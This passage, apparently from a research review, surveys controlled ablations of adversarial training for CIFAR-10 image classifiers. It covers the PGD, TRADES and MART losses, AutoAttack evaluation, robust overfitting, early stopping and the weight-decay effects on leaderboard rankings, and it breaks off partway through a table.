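# Controlled ablations of adversarial training: which ingredients explain the gains in robustness

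## Adversarial training and how ablations test its ingredients

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers resistant to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly and deliberately so that the classifier gets them wrong. At every training step, an attack alters the current images to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the altered images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) gave the method the form that most later work builds on. Its published model classifies about 44% of attacked test images correctly on the usual benchmark. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reached 64.20% without using photographs from outside the benchmark's training set.

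Papers in between changed the training loss, the network, the data and the settings, often several at once, so we cannot tell from the 20-point rise which changes mattered. An ablation is an experiment that changes or removes one ingredient, holds the rest fixed and measures the difference.

### Adversarial examples on CIFAR-10

Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker knows the network completely and may change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Changes this small should not alter the correct label. Papers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write the limit as 8/255.

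An attack can ruin a good classifier that has no working defence. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) tested a network trained with an earlier method, which penalised the network's gradients. The network correctly classified 95.34% of unaltered test images (its clean accuracy) but 0% of attacked ones (its robust accuracy).

### The training objective

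Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and f is the network, with parameters θ. The alteration δ comes from S, the set of all alterations within the limit. L is the loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. E is the average over the data. The attack searches for the δ that gives the inner maximum, and training adjusts θ to reach the outer minimum.

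No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one update:

δₖ₊₁ = proj( δₖ + α · sign( ∇L( f(x + δₖ; θ), y ) ) )

1. Start from a random alteration δ₀ inside the limit.
2. Compute the gradient ∇L with respect to the alteration. For each of the 3,072 numbers it shows whether an increase or a decrease would raise the loss.
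3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every number by the step size α in that direction.
4. Project: cut any total change that exceeds 8/255 back to 8/255.
5. Repeat from step 2 for the chosen number of steps.

Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 under the limit of 8. The DeepMind study *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) used ten steps of the same size (PGD-10). Once the attack ends, training treats the alteration as a constant and adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered image. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Neural networks and PGD meet neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily. Training with ten attack steps takes roughly ten times as much computation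 as ordinary training, which is one reason papers seldom repeat their runs.

The best-known alternative to this loss is TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues. They split the error under attack into two parts: images that the network already gets wrong, and images that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to push them across. Their loss has a term for each part. In the notation of Gowal and colleagues it is

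L( f(x; θ), y ) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x + δ; θ), f(x; θ) )

The first term is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are and is zero when they agree. The second term therefore penalises any change in prediction under attack, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The weight β (1/λ in the original paper) sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on ResNet-18, a small network, robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%.

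### Scoring with a strong attack

A better attack might succeed on an image where another failed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. For example, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how much this had distorted the literature. They built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and ran it on 49 published models. In all but one case the score came out below the one in the original paper. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. AutoAttack runs its attacks in order, each on the images that survived the ones before:

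- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy with a step size that adjusts itself. The steps start large, and the attack halves them when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far.
- APGD-T aims at nine wrong classes in turn and replaces the cross-entropy with a ratio of differences between the network's raw class scores. On a very confident network the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks to zero and PGD stops moving. Multiplying all the class scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so confidence alone cannot stall the attack.
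- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction, instead of the most damaging change within the limit.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It alters random square patches and keeps the changes that help.

A weak test can reverse the result of an ablation, not just inflate every score equally. Gowal and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss in the training attack with the margin between the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct one. Robust accuracy rose from 53.87% to 54.72% under a 40-step PGD attack, but fell from 50.80% to 48.79% under their strongest attacks. The change had made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing them, an effect known as gradient masking.

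DeepMind's papers call those strongest attacks AA+MT. This evaluation consists of AutoAttack's two PGD attacks, run with five restarts each, and MultiTargeted, which Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Ordinary PGD moves towards the wrong class that seems easiest to reach from its starting point, even though that class may be impossible to reach within the limit. MultiTargeted targets each wrong class in turn, trying to raise its score above that of the correct class. In a toy problem with three classes, PGD with two random starts succeeds 75% of the time, while MultiTargeted always succeeds. AutoAttack and AA+MT give nearly the same scores. For example, one widely used model gets 53.42% from AutoAttack and 53.38% from AA+MT.

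AA+MT leaves out FAB-T and Square Attack, and later evidence suggests that this makes little difference on ordinary adversarially trained networks. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) ran an ablation on AutoAttack with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three standard robust models, the two PGD attacks accounted for nearly all successful attacks. On a fourth model, whose defence obscures its gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate from about 76% to 86%.

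*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions the benchmark as a whole, arguing that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered images. This objection affects what the scores mean for a deployed system much more than it affects comparisons between training recipes.

### The ingredients, and the trouble with leaderboards

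A paper on adversarial training can change at least seven things. The table compares the baseline of Gowal and colleagues with the 64.20% model of Rebuffi and colleagues. In the network names, WRN stands for Wide ResNet, a common type of image network. The first number is its depth in layers, and the second is its width as a multiple of the base width. WRN-28-10 has 36 million parameters, and WRN-70-16 has 267 million.

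| Ingredient | Baseline, 50.80% | Recipe of 2021, 64.20% |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Cross-entropy on attacked images | TRADES |
| Training attack | PGD-10 on the cross-entropy | PGD-10 on the TRADES penalty |
| Network | WRN-28-10, ReLU activation | WRN-70-16, Swish activation |
| Data | CIFAR-10 training images | The same, plus 1 million images from a generative model trained on them |
| Augmentation | Pad and Crop (random shifts by up to four pixels), mirror flips | CutMix (pastes part of one image onto another and mixes the labels) |
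| Optimiser settings | Batches of 128, 200 passes through the data | Batches of 1,024, the equivalent of 800 passes |
| Checkpoint choice | Best score on held-out images | The same, with a running average of the parameters |

Every row differs, so the 13.4-point gap does not show how much any single row contributed. Leaderboards have this problem throughout. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up the public leaderboard that most papers cite. It lists each entry's clean and robust accuracy, its network, and whether it used extra data, which the organisers flag because extra data brings a clear advantage. It has no separate columns for the loss, the augmentation or the training schedule. More columns would not help much, because hardly any two entries differ in only one ingredient.

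Comparing published models can greatly overstate the benefit of a new loss, as TRADES shows. Croce and Hein measured 44.04% robust accuracy for the published model of Mądry and colleagues and 53.08% for the published TRADES model, a difference of about nine points. Gowal and colleagues trained models with both losses using the same code, network, schedule and checkpoint rule. Adversarial training reached 50.80% and TRADES 51.91%, a difference of 1.11 points, so most of the original gap must have come from something other than the loss.

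### Four ways to design an ablation

Rebuffi and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 with and without CutMix, and with and without 500,000 extra photographs from outside CIFAR-10, which gives four scores useful for comparing designs. Robust accuracy was 54.44% with neither, 57.50% with CutMix alone, 63.05% with the photographs alone and 62.06% with both.

The most common ablation design changes one thing from a baseline. Gowal and colleagues ran most of their study this way, using the same WRN-28-10 baseline each time. This design takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but it measures an ingredient's effect only when added to the plain baseline. In the example, CutMix gains 3.06 points.

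Removing one ingredient from the full recipe measures how much it contributes when all the others are present. This is the right design for testing whether a published method needs all its parts. Here it leads to the opposite conclusion about CutMix, because removing CutMix from the recipe with both changes raises the score by 0.99 points.

Papers that propose a combined method often add its ingredients one at a time and report the score after each addition. The gains sum to the total, but each gain depends on the order. If CutMix is added first, it raises the score by 3.06 points and the photographs then raise it by 4.56, for a total of 7.62. If the photographs are added first, they raise the score by 8.61 points and CutMix then lowers it by 0.99.

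The attack study by Melis and colleagues has the same feature. They added the attacks in AutoAttack's order, and FAB-T contributed almost nothing after APGD-T. Yet when Croce and Hein ran each attack separately on the model of Mądry and colleagues, FAB-T lowered robust accuracy to 44.75% and APGD-T to 44.28%. FAB-T is a strong attack, but it mostly succeeds on the same images as APGD-T.

Testing all combinations avoids the dependence on order and shows how ingredients affect each other. Write R for robust accuracy. The interaction between ingredients A and B is

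I = R(A and B) − R(A only) − R(B only) + R(neither)

It is zero when the two effects add up, negative when the pair achieves less than the sum of the separate gains, and positive when it achieves more. For CutMix and the photographs, I = 62.06 − 57.50 − 63.05 + 54.44 = −4.05 points. This equals the effect of CutMix with the photographs (−0.99) minus its effect without them (+3.06).

| Design | Settings to train for k ingredients | CutMix's credit in the example |
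|---|---|---|
| Change one thing from a baseline | k + 1 | +3.06 |
| Remove one thing from the full recipe | k + 1 | −0.99 |
| Add things cumulatively | k + 1 | +3.06 or −0.99, depending on the order |
| Test all combinations | 2ᵏ | Both figures, and the interaction of −4.05 |

The full design requires training many more models. Seven ingredients with two options each make 128 combinations, while any of the smaller designs needs only eight settings. Gowal and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to train each WRN-28-10 on 32 cores of Google's AI chips, so one run of every combination would take about 192 hours instead of 12. Larger networks would take far longer. In practice, researchers test every combination of only two or three ingredients and hope that the others matter less.

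The interaction between two ingredients can also depend on a third, such as network size. On the larger WRN-70-16, CutMix added 2.90 points without the photographs and 0.68 with them, so the interaction shrank to −2.22 points. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the smaller network lacks the capacity to use all the additional data.

Even this comparison changes more than the data. The runs with photographs also used larger batches, a longer schedule and a different setting for parameter averaging. Retuning the training to suit added data is often sensible, since a schedule tuned for one dataset may handicap another, but the measured effect then combines the photographs and the retuning.

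### How large a difference must be

Two runs with identical settings end with different scores because the initial parameters, image order and attack starting points are random. Gowal and colleagues trained their baseline ten times and got 50.80 ± 0.23%. Rebuffi and colleagues trained ten models with each of two augmentations and got 54.44 ± 0.39% for Pad and Crop and 57.50 ± 0.24% for CutMix.

If the ± figures are standard deviations between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, which is 0.33 points at the low end and 0.55 at the high end. Two runs of the same recipe will differ by less than 1.96 of these standard deviations 95% of the time, which is 0.6 points at the low end and 1.1 at the high end.

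The choice of test images also adds error, because another 10,000 images would give a slightly different score. For a robust accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.5 percentage points when p is near one half and n is 10,000. The error is smaller when comparing two models on the same images, because only images on which one model succeeds and the other fails affect the difference. If that happens on 10% of the images, a plausible but assumed figure, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.10/10,000), or 0.32 points.

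Combining the two sources of error gives a 95% threshold between 0.9 and 1.25 points. This is slightly too cautious, because the spread between runs already includes some of the test-set error. As a rule of thumb, a difference between two single runs is evidence of a real effect if it is at least about one point. A difference below 0.6 points is not evidence, and one in between is a reason to repeat the experiment.

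Averaging the baseline over more runs reduces the lead a new model needs to stand out from run-to-run noise. When the baseline is averaged over ten runs with a spread of 0.23, a single new model needs a lead of only about 0.5 points, and the 1.11-point lead for TRADES is well above that. The threshold is higher for interactions because they combine four scores, and is about 1.2 points with a spread of 0.3 per run. The interaction between CutMix and the photographs is −4.05 points, far beyond that.

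Both DeepMind papers train two models per setting and keep the one that scores better on 1,024 held-out images. With so few images, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about one point, under the same 10% assumption, so choosing between runs that differ by a few tenths of a point is close to random.

Testing many ingredients also produces false positives. Among twenty useless changes, each tested at the 95% confidence level, on average one will appear to make a difference. Leaderboards have the same problem. In a 2021 snapshot of RobustBench, the top two CIFAR-10 entries scored 66.58% and 65.88% under AutoAttack, a gap of 0.70 points between single models.

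## Early stopping versus newer training losses

The published TRADES model's nine-point lead shrank to about one point when DeepMind trained both losses under the same conditions. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) had already explained much of the gap by showing that the TRADES code ends training early, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained to the end of a long schedule. They concluded that plain adversarial training, stopped at the right moment, does as well as TRADES and almost every other recent refinement. Later comparisons confirm that early stopping matters a great deal, but they put TRADES one to two points ahead on CIFAR-10.

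### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 models on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs). Most runs used a variant of ResNet-18, and the main CIFAR-10 run used WRN-28-10. On CIFAR-10 they trained with PGD-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data). The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. On ImageNet they continued training robust models that another group had released.

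"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" reports that robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images jumped to 56.8% under PGD-10 shortly after the first drop in the learning rate. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. The paper named this decline robust overfitting and found it on every dataset it tested.

| Dataset | Limit | Best checkpoint | End of training | Drop in points |
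|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The end-of-training figures average the last five epochs. On ImageNet, results vary by about nine points from epoch to epoch, so the 22.8-point drop is approximate. The decline also appeared when the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the whole change (an ℓ2 limit) instead of to each pixel value. Under the ℓ2 limit, the decline ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 on ImageNet.

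In ordinary training, test accuracy tends to keep improving, so practitioners train for as long as they can and keep the last checkpoint. Doing the same in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy by eight points compared with the best checkpoint. Clean accuracy did not reveal this drop, since it rose slightly, from 86.1% at the best checkpoint to 86.6% at the end.

The timing suggests why early stopping recovers so much. While the learning rate is high, updates are probably too coarse to fit individual attacked images, so the network learns mainly what the images have in common. Smaller updates first refine those shared patterns, which would explain the jump, and then let the network fit peculiarities of single training images, which does not help on new images. The best checkpoint comes when most of the refinement is done but before most of the memorisation.

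Two further results fit this account. At every network width Rice and colleagues tried, the best checkpoint had lower robust accuracy on the training images than the final one. They also tried four smoother learning-rate schedules. Each reached a lower peak in robust test accuracy than the schedule with a sudden drop, and none prevented the decline that followed.

Researchers have not settled on what causes robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists it as a central failure of adversarial training. The paper cites two possible causes from earlier experiments, memorisation of non-robust examples and sharp loss landscapes, in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss steeply. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares perturbation limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 255 and finds that robust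 overfitting is mild at 2 and more severe at the larger limits.

Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, a collapse that can occur when the training attack takes only one step. In a run from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, although the network still resisted the one-step attack. A stronger attack on the training images reveals that collapse immediately, but it would not reveal robust overfitting because the network becomes more robust on those images.

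Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score inflates the result, because it uses the test set to make a training decision. Rice and colleagues measured this effect by setting aside 1,000 training images and choosing the checkpoint on those instead. ResNet-18 then reached 53.1% on the test set, against 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score. Nearly all of the gain from early stopping is therefore genuine, and a small held-out set is enough to obtain it.

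### Other remedies for overfitting

The same study tested standard methods for reducing overfitting on ResNet-18, tuning the strength of most of them. Two methods penalize large parameters, with an ℓ1 penalty on their absolute values or an ℓ2 penalty, better known as weight decay, on their squares. Of the two data augmentations, cutout masks a square of each image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The last method added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the training data, using labels from an ordinary classifier.

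| Remedy | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.1% (chosen checkpoint) | 53.3% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Extra photographs | 52.9% | 59.8% |

(For the ℓ2 penalty at the end of training, the paper prints both 44.8% and 48.6%. Only the first fits the 8.8-point drop it also reports.)

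No remedy used without early stopping beat early stopping alone. Penalties strong enough to remove the decline restricted the network so much that it scored equally poorly on training and test data. Adding Cutout, mixup or the ℓ2 penalty to early stopping changed its 53.3% result by at most 0.4 points, well within the noise between single runs.

Extra photographs were the exception, adding 6.5 points at the best checkpoint. The average robust accuracy at the end of training looks unimpressive because accuracy still swung by almost ten points between checkpoints after training had settled, so choosing a checkpoint remained essential. The gain fits the explanation that robust classification needs more training data than ordinary classification. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) traces this explanation to work from 2018.

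These tests cover each remedy alone or with early stopping, on one small network. They do not rule out gains from augmentation in other combinations, and later work found gains from combining it with weight averaging.

### Does plain training match TRADES?

TRADES also overfits. Its public code lowers the learning rate after epoch 75 and ends training one epoch later, close to peak robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues trained it on the longer schedule of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end. Their best checkpoint from plain adversarial training reached 57.7% against the 20-step PGD attack used in the TRADES paper, higher than both their TRADES rerun and the paper's own result of 56.6%.

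Croce and Hein also found a near tie under AutoAttack, with robust accuracy of 53.42% for the model that Rice and colleagues released and 53.08% for the published TRADES model. The first model is a WRN-34-20, twice as wide as the TRADES network. Wider networks are usually more robust, so the similar scores suggest that TRADES is the better loss.

TRADES outperforms plain training when both use the same network and early stopping. Gowal and colleagues found a 1.11-point lead for TRADES in such a comparison on WRN-28-10. With 500,000 extra photographs, they measured 58.41% for plain training and 59.45% for TRADES, a lead of 1.04 points. Both leads are probably too large to be run-to-run noise.

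Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found the probable reason for the earlier tie. The TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002 and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005, a difference that matters more than the choice of loss. On WRN-34-10, with each method at its usual settings, plain adversarial training reached 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack and TRADES reached 51.54%. With weight decay at 0.0005 for both, TRADES reached 53.83% and plain adversarial training 52.19%. TRADES was also ahead by 0.96 to 1.87 points in three more matched comparisons in the same study, which used a wider network or a different setting in the training attack.

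The lead need not come from the whole TRADES recipe, because TRADES changes both the loss and the attack that produces the training images. Gowal and colleagues tested all four combinations on WRN-28-10:

| Training attack maximises | Plain loss | TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 50.80% | 52.76% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 48.53% | 51.91% |

The TRADES loss raises the score by 1.96 points with the cross-entropy attack and by 3.38 points with the divergence attack. Without extra data, the divergence attack, which TRADES normally uses, lowers the score under either loss, though only slightly under the TRADES loss. With the extra photographs, TRADES scores higher with the divergence attack (59.45%) than with the cross-entropy attack (58.98%).

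Plain adversarial training can also close most of the gap without a new loss. When Gowal and colleagues raised the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 9.6/255 during training but kept 8/255 for testing, its robust accuracy rose to 51.81%, level with standard TRADES. Its clean accuracy was 83.60%, compared with 82.74% for TRADES. They saw no similar gain for TRADES, possibly because its penalty already trades clean accuracy for robustness. With the extra photographs, the larger limit brought plain training only to 58.77%, 0.68 points behind TRADES.

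The claim of Rice and colleagues holds only in a weaker form. Plain adversarial training is a strong baseline, but it does not equal TRADES on CIFAR-10 at matched settings. Early stopping raises CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD by about eight points. TRADES adds one to two points under stronger attacks when both methods use early stopping and the same weight decay. Most of the advantage that the original papers seemed to show came from the choice of checkpoint and the training settings.

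### MART and gains that depend on a weak attack

MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) is a 2020 loss that extends the idea behind TRADES. It combines a strengthened cross-entropy on attacked images with a penalty for predictions that change under attack, and weights the penalty more heavily for images that the network gets wrong even before the attack.

In the comparison by Gowal and colleagues, MART reached 51.93% without extra data, level with TRADES. With the extra photographs, it scored 58.25%, which was 1.2 points below TRADES and 0.16 points below plain training. The 0.16-point gap is within noise, which suggests that MART's advantage over plain training disappeared.

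A weaker attack would have made MART look more robust. A large MART network (WRN-70-16) trained with extra photographs scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under AA+MT. Some drop is normal under stronger attacks. The model of Rice and colleagues fell from 57.00% under AutoAttack's cross-entropy PGD to 53.42% under the full set. But a drop of more than ten points suggests gradient masking.

One known cause is the vanishing gradient of very confident networks, the problem that APGD-T is built to avoid. Croce and Hein trace it to the formula for the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image x:

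∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

where zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, pᵢ is the resulting probability, and y is the correct class. When p_y is close to 1, every other probability is close to 0, so both terms vanish. In one published model nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero in computer arithmetic, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant leaves every decision unchanged, yet it restored the gradient and gave a much lower estimate of robust accuracy. Overconfidence is only one cause of masking, and the drop in MART's score does not identify which cause applies there.

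Early stopping can make the problem worse if the checkpoint is chosen by its accuracy under PGD, because this favours checkpoints where PGD happens to miss adversarial examples. Gowal and colleagues therefore recommend using strong attacks on the validation set as well as the test set.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some TRADES runs score far higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. Small batches, a low weight on the penalty, a high learning rate and more classes make this gap more likely.

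### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) compared plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART on ResNet-18 as baselines for their own method. They averaged three runs and used the checkpoint with the best PGD-20 score. On CIFAR-10, MART reached 53.00% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 50.61% for plain adversarial training. MART had no lead under AutoAttack, and TRADES had no consistent advantage on other datasets.

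| Dataset and type of limit | Plain | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, per pixel value | 46.74% | 47.62% | 46.70% |
| CIFAR-100, per pixel value | 25.02% | 24.51% | 25.00% |
| Tiny ImageNet, per pixel value | 17.07% | 16.60% | 17.18% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 66.36% | 65.93% | 66.28% |
| CIFAR-100, Euclidean | 39.27% | 40.15% | 39.85% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Euclidean | 40.90% | 42.33% | 42.22% |

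TRADES beats plain training in three of the table's six rows and loses in the other three. Most of the differences are under one point, so the table does not establish a winner in each row, but it suggests that the ranking of the losses on CIFAR-10 does not hold generally. On CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel limit, TRADES led by 0.88 points, but its clean accuracy was 3.25 points lower.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) offers a broader comparison, though of a different kind of training, with 1,440 configurations that adapt pretrained networks to six small datasets. Both losses use the same training attack, and each configuration has its own tuned settings, so the comparison avoids the unequal treatment that misled earlier work. TRADES ranks higher overall, and its advantage grows with network size. It does best in convolutional and hybrid networks, while the two losses are about equal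 in attention-based networks. The ranking combines clean accuracy with performance under three kinds of adversarial attack and common distortions such as blur, so it does not translate into points of AutoAttack accuracy.

How much a new method appears to improve robustness still depends on the baseline. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty training methods, most of them designed to save computation, using one ResNet-18 recipe and the same rule for choosing checkpoints. Plain adversarial training scored 44.33% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 50.49% with weight averaging. NuAT, which penalises inconsistent predictions around each image, scored 50.10% in less than half the training time. That is almost six points above the first baseline but 0.39 below the second. Pan and Yao state that the new methods all use weight averaging, so the second baseline is the fair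 comparison, and it shows that NuAT saves computation but doesn't add robustness.

Their results also include a false gain like MART's. ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, had a mean accuracy of 50.74% under PGD-10, higher than plain training without averaging. Under AutoAttack, the mean over its three runs was 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. At least one run must have lost most of its robustness under AutoAttack while still scoring well under PGD-10, the attack used to select its checkpoint.

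## Weight decay and other overlooked settings

The weight decay that distorted the comparison between TRADES and plain adversarial training is one of many settings that papers mention only in passing. Pang and colleagues collected these settings for 21 methods published between 2018 and 2020, partly by reading the released code, and then measured how much each one affected robustness. Weight decay had a larger effect than most of the new methods did, while most of the other settings they tested had small effects.

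### Twenty-one methods, nineteen recipes

Of the 21 methods listed, only the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and two later methods have identical settings. Among the others, the batch size (the number of images behind each parameter update) ranges from 32 to 256, the initial learning rate from 0.01 to 0.3, and the length of training from 30 to 300 epochs. Nine of the 21 methods use a weight decay of 0.0002, eight use 0.0005 and four use 0.0001. Only TRADES and Rice and colleagues stop training early. A new method may therefore beat an older one only because their settings differ.

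Pang and colleagues took their default recipe from Rice and colleagues and changed one setting at a time. The default is plain adversarial training with PGD-10, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, batches of 128 and a weight decay of 0.0005. Training lasts 110 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 that falls tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 105. Pang and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10. This recipe gives 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack on ResNet-18 and 52.19% on WRN-34-10.

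Almost every result in the study comes from a single run. The exceptions are two TRADES settings with five runs each. Their standard deviations were 0.10 and 0.24 points, so differences below about 0.6 points are weak evidence here too.

### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero at each training step. Leaving momentum aside, the update is

w ← w − η ( ∇L + λw )

where w stands for the parameters, η is the learning rate, ∇L is the gradient of the training loss and λ is the weight decay. Pang and colleagues describe the values in common use as slightly different, but the largest is five times the smallest. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the usual momentum of 0.9, the λ term alone would halve a parameter in about 3.5 epochs at 0.0005 and in about 18 epochs at 0.0001.

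| Network | Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

Raising weight decay from the lowest value to the highest increases accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.76 points on the narrower network and 5.68 on the wider one. Clean accuracy changes by less than a point, so tuning on clean images would give a researcher almost no reason to prefer one value. The effect also outweighs that of network size. WRN-34-20 with a weight decay of 0.0002 scores three points lower than a network half as wide with 0.0005. Rice and colleagues had also varied weight decay, but their grid started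 at 0.0005 and rose by factors of ten, so it missed the lower values that most other papers used.

Weight decay may affect robust accuracy much more than clean accuracy because robust accuracy depends on how far an image is from the decision boundary, while clean accuracy depends only on which side the image is on. Pang and colleagues plotted slices through the space of images around test examples and found that the network with a weight decay of 0.0005 had decision boundaries further from the images. The slices cover only a few images, so they illustrate this explanation but don't prove it.

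Robust overfitting can explain at most part of the robustness gap between networks trained with low and high weight decay. Networks with low weight decay learned faster at first but began to overfit earlier, so their robustness might already have peaked by epoch 100, when the learning rate fell. To check this, Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate just before overfitting set in, at epochs 40 and 45 for the two smaller weight decay values. These networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one trained with a weight decay of 0.0005 but remained less robust.

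Weight decay has a smaller effect in forms of adversarial training that need less compute. Pang and colleagues also tested FastAT, which uses one attack step, and FreeAT, which reuses gradient computations. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 1.07 points to FastAT and 1.42 to FreeAT, compared with 3.47 for the default recipe. They trained both for far fewer epochs (15 and 24), which leaves less time for overfitting.

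### TRADES back on top of the leaderboard

In a second test, Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0002. They compared the result with the public AutoAttack ranking of models trained without extra data, which had separate lists for the nearly identical perturbation limits of 8/255 and 0.031.

| Limit | Model | Network | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | Published TRADES model | WRN-34-10 | 53.08% |
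| 0.031 | Previous best | WRN-34-10 | 53.34% |
| 0.031 | Retrained TRADES, mean of five runs | WRN-34-10 | 54.28% |
| 8/255 | Previous best | WRN-34-20 | 53.74% |
| 8/255 | Retrained TRADES, mean of five runs | WRN-34-10 | 53.94% |
| 8/255 | Retrained TRADES | WRN-34-20 | 54.39% |

Once well tuned, a method from 2019 overtook every later method on both lists. Its leads of 0.2 to 0.9 points are small, but they show that the later methods had no clear advantage over it.

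Besides raising weight decay, the code released by Pang and colleagues trains TRADES for 110 epochs, whereas the published model was trained for 76. When both runs lasted 110 epochs, the higher weight decay added 2.0 to 2.9 points on WRN-34-10 and 3.0 to 3.8 on WRN-34-20, which the paper's text rounds to about four. The gain over the published model was only 1.2 points, because the 110-epoch run with the old weight decay scored 51.85%, 1.2 points below the published model. Longer training at a high learning rate probably gave the weakly regularised network more time to overfit, so part of the benefit of higher weight decay was to limit overfitting during the longer schedule.

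### Settings with small effects

The table shows how each change moved the score from the baseline of its own study. The first two columns of results are from Pang and colleagues, who used AutoAttack. The last column is from the parallel experiments of Gowal and colleagues on WRN-28-10, which used AA+MT. A range means that the same change was tested at several strengths.

| Change | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 | WRN-28-10 (DeepMind) |
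|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate warm-up | −0.14 to −0.39 | −0.06 to −0.44 | not tested |
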